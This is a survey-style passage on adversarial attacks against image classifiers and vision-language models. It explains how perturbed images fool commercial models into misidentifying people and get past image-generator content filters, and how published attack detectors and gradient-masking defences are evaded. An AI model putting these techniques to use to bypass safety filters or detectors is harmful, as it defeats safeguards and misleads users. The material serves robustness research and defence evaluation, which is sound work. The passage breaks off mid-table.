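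The attacker picks a source image, which people will see, and a target, which the model should perceive instead. The target can be another image or a phrase. The attack then solves

maximise Σ_f Sim(f(x), f(target)) subject to ‖x − x_source‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the public encoders f and Sim is cosine similarity. The researchers ran ordinary projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps, usually with ε = 8/255, and varied the image slightly at each step to improve transfer. They deliberately avoided new techniques, because they wanted to show how little skill an attacker needs.

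| Test | Altered images | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls an authentic historical photograph fake | 8 | 6 | 37.5–100% |
| Model names the attacker's chosen person | 90 | 4 | 22–54% |
| Model fails to name the person actually shown | 90 | 4 | 84–96% |
| Image generator accepts prohibited source images | 100 | 3 | 70–100% |

On the photographs, Claude Opus 4.6 was fooled least often. GPT-5.4 was fooled 67.5% of the time, Grok 4.2 97.5% of the time, and a Gemini 3 model every time. The identity test left out GPT-5.4 and Claude because they decline to identify people. Among the rest, Grok named the attacker's chosen person most often and Gemini 3.1 Pro least often. In the last test, the generators had refused every unaltered image. In two further tests, of rules that protect public figures or apply only to some subjects, the attacks succeeded 86% and 81% of the time. In individual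 demonstrations, attacks also led models to give unsafe advice and recommend inferior products.

None of these tests required the models to lie or break their rules. When the encoder maps an image of one thing to the vectors of another, the language model can describe the second thing truthfully and still mislead a user who sees the first. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the request looks harmless to the model. Zhang and colleagues plan their attacks by imagining an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives, then asking which picture would make an honest model give the desired answer. Because the attack relies on honest answers, no picture would make a model that can check the news say that an event happened when it didn't, unless the attacker can also word the question misleadingly.

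It is unclear why the image generators' output still showed the original subject. Zhang and colleagues suggest that whether a request is accepted depends on the embedding, while the new picture is based on the visible content.

The attack has several weaknesses. Models read text well, so pictures of packaging needed a budget of 32/255. Long answers sometimes named the hidden target, and the changes are often visible at high resolution. When shown both versions of a picture, three of the models answered that they depicted different people but correctly identified the altered one. With ε = 4/255, attempts to impose a chosen identity almost always failed. The researchers also chose suitable sources and targets by hand, so the success rates do not apply to arbitrary pairs of images. However, a real attacker could test many pairs privately and use only those that work, so Zhang and colleagues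 regard their figures as lower bounds.

Newer models remain vulnerable to stronger versions of the attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested five of them with 1,000 image pairs and a perturbation limit of 16/255. An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the altered image was close enough to its description of the target. Success ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6% on Claude Opus 5.

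Their attack matches local parts of the two images as well as the images as a whole, and averages over changes in brightness and colour. Without that averaging, mean success on six slightly older models fell from 85.5% to 67.5% in a smaller test, which supports the view that overfitting to the surrogate limits transfer. In the full test on those six models, two earlier attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time and the new one 75%, so a model that resists one transfer attack may fail against another. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports similar attacks on frontier models and failures of image moderation, but warns that its rates do not show that every untested model is equally vulnerable.

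### What secret weights are worth

Keeping the model secret makes attacks less reliable and easier to notice. Against the face detectors, the success rate fell from over 99% with the model known to between 7% and 20% with one arbitrary surrogate. An attacker who relies on queries has to send the provider many near-copies of the same input, which the provider can count, limit or charge for. If the provider returns labels without scores, the attacker needs thousands of queries instead of dozens or hundreds.

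These benefits shrink when the secret model resembles a public one. A company that adapts a public encoder can hide the final weights but not the encoder's pretraining, and shared pretraining was among the strongest predictors of transfer between face detectors. The commercial vision-language models may not contain any of the encoders that Zhang and colleagues used, but they represented images similarly enough for the attacks to transfer.

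Publishing the weights removes even this obstacle. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos ran PGD directly on two open models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, and reduced the accuracy of both on questions about images. Llama lost less accuracy, although it had been less accurate on unaltered images. Anyone can prepare an attack on such a model privately, then use it against a product that runs the same weights, as happened with Gmail's file-type classifier. A model on a phone falls between published and hidden weights, because even an owner who cannot extract the weights can often query the model as much as they like without the provider seeing it.

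All this assumes that the attacker wants gradients. Zhang and colleagues accept that simpler methods, such as stickers or unusual inputs, often achieve the same ends, and the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined support this. Zhang and colleagues reply that a user who sees an ordinary picture has no reason to doubt the model's answer, whereas a sticker would reveal the trick. This is persuasive for false identifications and unsafe advice, but less so for content filters, because people who want prohibited content don't mind visible changes as long as they can still recognise it. An attacker there might do just as well by cropping or blurring the image, and keeping the weights secret would do little to prevent that.

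## Fooling a classifier and its attack detector together

Classifying altered inputs correctly has proved hard, so many researchers have tried to detect the alteration instead. An attack detector only has to determine whether someone has altered a picture, not what it originally showed. The attacker can respond by looking for a single input that fools both the classifier and the detector.

Most detectors compute a score and reject any input that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more unmodified inputs. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of unmodified inputs that the detector rejects. A service that receives a million unmodified images a day would reject 50,000 of them at a rate of 5% and 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, and Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report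 at least the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### What detectors look for

Some detectors are neural networks trained on both natural and adversarial examples. The detector can be a separate network that takes as input either the image or the classifier's activations (the outputs of its inner units). In a variant, the classifier itself has an extra class for adversarial inputs.

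Other detectors use statistical tests to check whether an input resembles natural data. One uses principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns, and checks whether the patterns that hardly vary in natural images are unusually strong. Another uses a kernel density estimate, as the mimicry term did in the attack on PDF filters. The estimate measures how close the input's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label.

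A third approach is to change the input or the network slightly and see whether the answer stays the same, because many adversarial examples lie close to a boundary between classes. The dropout detector runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. If F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r, the detector computes

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²,

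which is zero if all the runs agree. Suppose two runs give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their squared lengths are 0.82 and 0.50, with an average of 0.66. The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3), whose squared length is 0.58, so U is 0.08. With the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used for handwritten digits, the detector would reject this input.

### Ten detectors, all evaded

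Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran their own smallest-change attack on the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed. For example, a network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

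They then designed an attack for each detector, using full knowledge of it, and evaded all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness and three added a little. The other two helped only on simple data. The table shows how much larger the changes had to be for some of the detectors, measured as the mean L2 distance from the original image.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
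|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an "adversarial" class | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Testing a detector only against attackers unaware of it can be misleading. The separate network proposed by Gong and colleagues caught 98% of such attacks on handwritten digits, but attacks that took the detector into account always succeeded. Their mean distance from the original images was only slightly larger, at 2.31 instead of 2.05. If the change were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, each pixel would change by 0.083 instead of 0.073. On CIFAR-10, the detector was of little use even against unaware attackers, because it had to reject 40% of harmless images to catch 70% of attacks.

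Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. In the digit collection, the pixels around the edge of an image are almost always exactly zero, but ordinary attacks change them slightly, which is why principal component analysis could separate natural digits from adversarial ones. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. The kernel density detector also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of their new class than the original images did of their own.

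An attacker doesn't always need access to the detector. Carlini and Wagner split the digit data in half, trained a defended classifier with an "adversarial" class on each half, and attacked one using only the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distance of 5.3. Transfer between undefended classifiers had also succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distance of 5.1.

### One function for both models

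To attack the separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function. Let Z₁ to Z_N be the classifier's logits, and let D be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it rejects the input. The combined function keeps the N logits and adds one more score for an imaginary "adversarial" class:

G_{N+1} = (D + 1) × (the highest of Z₁ to Z_N).

If D is positive, the extra score is larger than every logit, so G outputs "adversarial". If D is negative, the extra score is smaller than the highest logit, so G outputs the classifier's answer. An attacker can then treat G as an ordinary classifier with N + 1 classes and look for an input that G assigns to the chosen wrong class.

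In an invented example with three classes, the correct answer is class 1 and the attacker wants class 2. As in the attack on a classifier alone, the penalty is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, with a minimum of zero.

| Input | Logits | D | Extra score | Winner | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 3, 1 | −0.4 | 3 | Class 1 | 2 |
| Fools only the classifier | 3, 5, 1 | 0.4 | 7 | "Adversarial" | 2 |
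| Fools both | 3, 5, 1 | −0.2 | 4 | Class 2 | 0 |

An attack on the classifier alone would stop at the input in the middle row, because class 2 already has the highest logit. The combined function still gives a penalty of 2 there, so the attack continues until the detector accepts the input.

The function works only if the highest logit is positive. With logits of −1, −3 and −5 and a detector score of 0.4, the extra score is −1.4, so class 1 has the highest score even though the detector rejects the input. Adding a large enough constant to every logit fixes this without changing the classifier's probabilities. With 10 added, the logits are 9, 7 and 5, and the extra score is 12.6, which is now the highest.

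Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear, so a single value of their attack's constant c can work throughout, as it does with logits.

### How the choice of loss decides the result

The same approach failed against the dropout detector at first. Carlini and Wagner replaced D with U(x) minus the threshold, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. No single value of c worked because U depends on probabilities instead of logits.

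They then left U out of the loss. They fixed several random versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and added up the usual logit penalties for all of them. If every version gives the target class, a new random version will probably give it too, and U will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed much larger changes, about five times as large on CIFAR-10, though people still could not see them there. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. It would have looked far stronger than it was if they had stopped at the first loss.

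A more common approach is to minimise a weighted sum, L(x) + λg(x), where L is the loss for the attacker's chosen class and g is the detector's score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. If λ is too high, the attack keeps lowering a detector score that is already low enough, and uses up the perturbation budget while the classifier still answers correctly. If λ is too low, it keeps lowering the classifier loss after the classifier is fooled, while the detector still flags the input. They call this *perturbation waste*. The right λ may also change during the attack, in which case no fixed value works throughout.

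Their first remedy is to work on one model at a time. At each step, the attack follows the classifier's gradient if the input doesn't yet have the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does. But a step that helps with one model can undo progress on the other, so their second remedy removes the part of each step that would affect the other model.

For example, suppose the gradient of L is (2, 1) and the gradient of g is (−1, 1). A step of −0.1 × (2, 1) lowers L by about 0.5 but raises the detector's score by 0.1. To avoid this, the attacker subtracts the part of (2, 1) that lies along (−1, 1), which leaves (1.5, 1.5). To a first approximation, a step of −0.1 × (1.5, 1.5) lowers L by 0.45 and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

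Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They tried both methods on three of them, but only the second on the detector that uses pixel statistics, because that detector was slow to run. The table gives the best result for each detector, with an L∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong answer chosen at random as the target and the detector accepted the input.

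| What the detector uses | Success in the original paper | At 5% false alarms | At 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses that attract attacks | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Activations in dense layers | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier on a transformed image | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

With the more common budget of 8/255, the attacks succeeded every time at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Neither method was always better. Against the detector that used dense layers, attacking one model at a time succeeded in 83% of cases, and the modified steps succeeded in only 37%. The pixel-statistics result applies to a simplified detector, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original's final classifier with a small neural network. They warn researchers not to apply their method blindly to new defences.

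A loss can also fail by rewarding changes that don't help the attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found this problem in the evaluation of a system with one adversarially trained detector per class. The system chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the input if that score is too low. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 4 and the best wrong class scores 1, raising both by 3 gives 7 and 4. The attacker's loss improves from 1 to 4, but the system still chooses the correct class.

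Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class, raised its score until it exceeded the others, and only then raised it further to avoid rejection. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from the reported 55% to 37%. A similar change to the attack reduced it from 30% to 11% for a version that used a separate classifier. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only another percentage point. They could not bring either figure to zero, so these detectors, which were trained on attacks, kept some robustness.

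### Copying the representation of a natural input

An attacker can avoid writing a loss for the detector by making the altered image look natural inside the network. This is *feature matching*, which Sabour and colleagues introduced. In the notation of *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker starts from a source image I_s, picks a natural guide image I_g, and solves

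minimise ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ,

where φ_k(I) is the list of activations in layer k. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, the attacker has to choose a guide image and a layer, but no target label. If the match is close, every later layer computes nearly the same values as for the guide image, so the classifier gives the guide's label. A detector that uses only those layers also gets nearly the same values as it would from a natural image, whatever statistic it computes from them.

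Tramèr and colleagues used this idea against a detector that adds random noise to the input. The detector measures the predicted class's lead in logits over each other class, and rejects the input if noise reduces any lead too much. Suppose a natural picture has a lead of 6, which noise reduces to 5. PGD maximizes confidence, so it might produce a lead of 20, which noise reduces to 12. A smallest-change attack stops just past the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1, which noise turns into a deficit of 4. The reductions are 1, 8 and 4.1, so a threshold of 2 would catch both attacks and accept the natural picture.

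The original paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks within a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image to match the logits of a natural image from another class, so that its top class led the others by a normal margin. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and more computation caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

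Another system combined three networks, random sampling, four scoring terms and a detector. Minimising the detector's statistic directly was slow and did not work. On CIFAR-10, the system's first stage was a pretrained network that extracted features, and Tramèr and colleagues made an input's features match those of a natural image from another class. The later stages then behaved as if they had received that other image, and the attack succeeded every time.

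Feature matching isn't always possible within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to match an adversarially trained classifier's logits to those of another class, so the attack on the noise detector would probably fail if the detector protected such a classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues used a different method against a detector that rejects an input if noise changes the prediction too much, or if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the label. The first test catches inputs close to the decision boundary, and the second catches inputs too far from it. The original evaluation used a loss with four terms to try to pass both tests, which Tramèr and colleagues thought was too complicated to optimise. They instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. This attack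 reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector caught none of the images.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Defeating individual detectors doesn't show whether the next one will work, but Tramèr (2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier for changes half as large.

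Here "detector" means the whole system, which either labels an input or rejects it. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for each input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. The first requirement rules out a system that rejects everything. A classifier cannot reject inputs, so it is robust on x at distance ε/2 only if it correctly labels every input within ε/2 of x.

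Tramèr builds the classifier from the detector as follows.

1. Run the detector on the input, z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker changes x into an input z at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts z, the label given to z must be correct, because z is within ε of x.

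If the detector rejects z, the search is certain to find an input that the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different input, w, but w is also within ε/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. Because w is that close to x and the detector accepts it, the detector's label for w must be correct.

The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unmodified images, because it returns the same label whenever the detector gives one.

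An example with one feature shows why the distance is halved. Let x = 10 and ε = 8. The detector accepts values from 9 to 11 as class A, rejects everything else from 2 to 18, and accepts values above 18 as class B. If the attacker moves the input to 13, the classifier searches from 9 to 17, finds only values labelled A, and answers correctly. If the attacker moves it to 15, more than ε/2 from x, the classifier searches from 11 to 19 and may find either 11, labelled A, or 18.5, labelled B.

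Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

### What published detectors had implied

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Experts would doubt this, because the best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. The second is that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. By the theorem, such a detector would give a classifier as robust as the one in the first claim, so the second claim deserves equal scepticism, though it may sound less remarkable because detection seems easier.

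He then examined 14 published detectors. Many papers had not reported robust accuracy in his sense, so he calculated a conservative lower bound by subtracting the clean error, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19%. That implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4, and hence a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, compared with 10% for the best known classifier.

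For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than any known at the time. The table gives five of the 14.

| Detector | Images and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Principal components | ImageNet, L∞ of 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
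| Noise and number of steps | ImageNet, L∞ of 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Noise | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Some of the 12 have narrow margins, such as 7% against 5%, which are weak grounds for suspicion by themselves. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and assumed the results held for all attacks.

Tramèr's check can expose implausible claims, but passing it doesn't show that a claim is true. The noise detector in the last row is one of the two that passed, yet feature matching had already evaded it every time.

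### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof is not practical. Whenever the detector rejects an input, the classifier has to search a region containing an enormous number of images, and for a neural network no efficient method is guaranteed to find one that the detector accepts. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector, even if every robust classifier is slow. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, and the theorem does not show that detection is also hard on those tasks.

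Tramèr replies that computation doesn't seem to limit today's robust classifiers. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. His construction needs no more data than the detector did and uses its extra computation only when it classifies an input. Nobody knows how to use extra computation at that stage to gain robustness, so a detector that implied such a classifier would still be a surprise. This judgement is based on current methods, and a new one could overturn it.

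The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an equally slow detector at ε. Results for systems with mathematical guarantees fit his view. One classifier guaranteed 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separately developed detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255. With both perturbation limits doubled, the guarantees were 33% and 32%.

The proof also depends on the triangle inequality, so it covers only changes measured by a true distance. Tramèr gives the example of a sticker placed on an image. People usually measure the sticker's size by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, which doesn't satisfy the inequality. The theorem also doesn't apply to malware when the attacker can add as much material as they like, because there is no limit ε to halve.

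A detector can also benefit from information that the theorem doesn't cover. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with *transduction*, in which the model sees the unlabelled test inputs, including any altered ones, and adapts to them before it answers. The paper reports 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier it cites. This result would pass Tramèr's check, because classifiers had already reached 79% at half that perturbation size, 4/255. But the method requires retraining for new inputs, which many services could not do for every request.

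### Two detectors from November 2026

Some designers of recent detectors still don't attack them directly, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) do in *Learning to Verify*. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on adversarial examples designed to mislead both networks. The verifier's score is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the classifier's answer, and the system rejects the answer when the score is high. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) had already described training a detector on such examples as a game in which the attacker raises the detector's loss and the defender lowers it.

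The main tests used attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the verifier at the same time. With thresholds that rejected about 5% of natural CIFAR-10 images, 57% of the successful attacks within an L∞ budget of 8/255 got past the verifier. Four simpler detectors, each attacked through its own score, let through 97% to 100% on the three image collections tested. The verifier's advantage came almost entirely from training on attacks aimed at it. Without that training, 99.8% got through.

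The results are much weaker at the 1% false-alarm rate that Carlini and Wagner recommend, where the verifier caught 21.5% of the L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

It also let through 96% of attacks with an L2 budget of 3.0, but that budget is very large for such small images. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74. On STL-10, whose images have nine times as many pixels, the same change gives 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 is relatively tight, which may be why only 38% of the L2 attacks got through.

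The verifier's results pass Tramèr's check. The classifier is right on about 93% of natural images, the system accepts about 94.5% of those, and the verifier stops about 43% of attacks that fool the classifier. Multiplying these gives a robust accuracy of roughly 38% at 8/255, far below the 66.6% that Palumbo and colleagues cite for an ordinary robust classifier. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but the verifier's main advantage seems to be that it leaves the original classifier's answers intact. The 38% may also be too high, because each attack aimed at one chosen wrong class, and an attacker who accepts any wrong answer has more chances to succeed.

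The loss used in the tests may also have weakened the attacks. The formula that Vashagh and Razavi-Far give for their training attacks lowers the verifier's confidence in the correct class. To evade the system, an attacker needs the verifier to be confident in the chosen wrong class, and lowering one probability doesn't necessarily raise the other. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the test attacks as joint but don't give the loss. If it has the same form as the training formula, the attacks probably wasted part of their budget.

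*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports much better figures from a much easier test. Its detector protects the image encoder CLIP, used here as a classifier. The detector averages three scores computed from CLIP's inner layers and rejects an image only if both the average and a linear SVM flag it. With a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it rejected 27 of 100,000 natural images. It caught all but one of 3,066 successful PGD attacks with a budget of 3/255, and at least 99.48% of attacks in each of the five settings tested.

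Wan and Yang assume an attacker with full access to CLIP, but all five attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector. Carlini and Wagner call this a zero-knowledge test. Gong's detector caught 98% of attacks in the same kind of test and none once the attacker knew about it. VoteAlign's very low false-alarm rate is an improvement for a service whose attackers don't know about the detector. The results are little evidence of how it would perform against attackers who do. An obvious approach for them would be to include the scores and the SVM in a joint loss, or to try to match the activations of a natural image, since both the scores and the SVM are smooth functions of CLIP's activations.

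Wan and Yang's comparison shows how much a detector's detection rate can depend on the attack. TTP, an earlier detector, caught 99.8% of APGD attacks that used cross-entropy but only 59% of those that used the ratio of logit differences. CSR, another earlier detector, fell from 99% to 19%. In both cases the attacker changed only the loss used against the classifier and did not try to evade the detector. VoteAlign caught 99.48% after the same change, so it generalises better across these attacks.

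Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to expect VoteAlign to do worse against an attack aimed at it. If its detection rate held for every possible change up to 3/255, Tramèr's construction would turn an undefended CLIP model into a classifier that resists nearly every change up to 1.5/255. Undefended image classifiers normally fail against changes that small. The ImageNet network mentioned earlier was fooled by changing the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of only 1/255.

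## Defences that hide the gradient, and how it is recovered

A detector adds a second model for the attacker to fool, but the gradients of both models remain usable. Other defences cause gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist within the budget but following the gradient no longer leads to them. Gradient masking occurred unintentionally in the neural networks that filtered PDF files.

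*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examines defences whose design inevitably masks the gradient. It identifies three causes of masking and gives a way to overcome each.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding has no useful derivative | Use a smooth stand-in to calculate the gradient |
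| Random gradients | Each run of the defence gives a different gradient | Average over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of steps shrinks the gradient to nothing or blows it up | Change variables to avoid the chain |

### A stand-in for rounding

A defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies the rest of the gradient by this zero, so PGD's steps leave the image unchanged.

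*Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA) gets round this. A network computes its answer in a forward pass, from input to output, and its gradient in a backward pass, from output to input. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and swaps the troublesome step for a smooth function on the backward pass. Rounding changes a pixel only a little, so if g is the rounding, then g(x) ≈ x and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. For a classifier with loss f, this gives

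∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

The attacker calculates the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and uses it to change the unrounded one.

In an invented example with two pixels, the correct class leads by 3u₁ − 2u₂ + 0.3, where u₁ and u₂ are the rounded pixel values. The attacker sets the derivative of the rounding to 1, which makes the gradient of the lead (3, −2). To shrink the lead, the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second in steps of 0.04.

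| Step | Image | After rounding | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.45, 0.65) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 1 | (0.41, 0.69) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.37, 0.73) | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.1 |

The first step seems to have no effect. The second step moves the second pixel past 0.7, where its rounded value jumps, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

The real rounding has to stay in the forward pass. An attacker who ignored it might stop at (0.31, 0.69), where the unrounded lead is −0.15, but the defence would round this image back to (0.4, 0.6) and classify it correctly. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, similarly found that converting AutoAttack's images back to whole-number pixel values undid about 38% of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using a stand-in in both the forward and backward passes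 made their attacks far weaker or useless.

The stand-in can be any smooth function that resembles the original step. *Thermometer encoding*, for instance, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The attack on this defence replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA usually takes more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

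### Averaging, and changing variables

If a defence makes random choices, a change that works in one run may fail in the next. *Expectation over Transformation* (EOT) tells the attacker to optimise the average over those choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation. The attacker estimates the right-hand side by running the defence several times at each step. Ten runs per step were enough against a network that randomly switched off some of its units.

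Another defence enlarged a 299-pixel image to a random size below 331 and placed it at a random position on a 331-pixel square. This gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and its designers thought an attack over many of them "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a fresh sample of these combinations at each step. It succeeded on every image, even when an attack counted only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

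Some defences run an optimisation of their own, feeding the output of each step into the next, which creates a long chain of computation. The gradient through the chain is the product of the derivatives of all the steps, so it can become very small or very large. For example, a hundred derivatives of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred of 1.1 to about 14,000.

The remedy is to search only among inputs that the defence leaves unchanged. For a defence g, the attacker finds a function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z), writes the input as x = h(z), and searches over z. Suppose a defence moves any two-pixel image, in a thousand tiny steps, to the nearest image whose pixels are equal. It doesn't change images of the form (z, z), so an attacker who considers only those can compute the gradient without differentiating through the thousand steps.

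### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, each under the conditions stated in its own paper. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held.

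| Defence (L∞ budget of 0.031) | Images | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust than adversarial training alone did, which kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, and it didn't hold up against a stronger one.

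PixelDefend uses an image-generating model to replace an input with a more probable image nearby. Its designers considered an attack through the whole process impractical because the gradients would vanish and it would take too much computation. BPDA avoided both problems by treating the process as if it left the image unchanged when calculating the gradient.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator G can produce. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, and the changes needed were only 1.46 times as large as without the defence. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them. The real one searches for the closest image imperfectly, so it changed them and the attack failed. BPDA then succeeded 45% of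 the time. The remaining accuracy seems to come from the defence working less precisely than its designers intended.

### Warning signs

The same paper lists five results that suggest masking. Each is something that could not happen if the attack were working properly.

- A one-step attack beats a repeated one. The repeated attack could have reached the same point, so it must have got stuck.
- An attack without the gradient beats one with it. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
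- An attack with no limit on its changes doesn't always succeed. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one of something else, and no classifier can get that right.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. The examples exist, so the search missed them.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Every change that the small budget allows is still available.

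Results in the original papers for two of the 2018 defences had shown such signs. Adversarial examples computed on a different model reduced the hardened thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A Carlini–Wagner attack with no distance limit fooled even the weakest version of Defense-GAN only 30% of the time.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, train image classifiers by reinforcement learning to make their gradients unhelpful to attackers. The network picks a label partly at random, and training reinforces the choice only if it is right. On CIFAR-10 this defence worked very well against plain PGD but hardly at all against other attacks.

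| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
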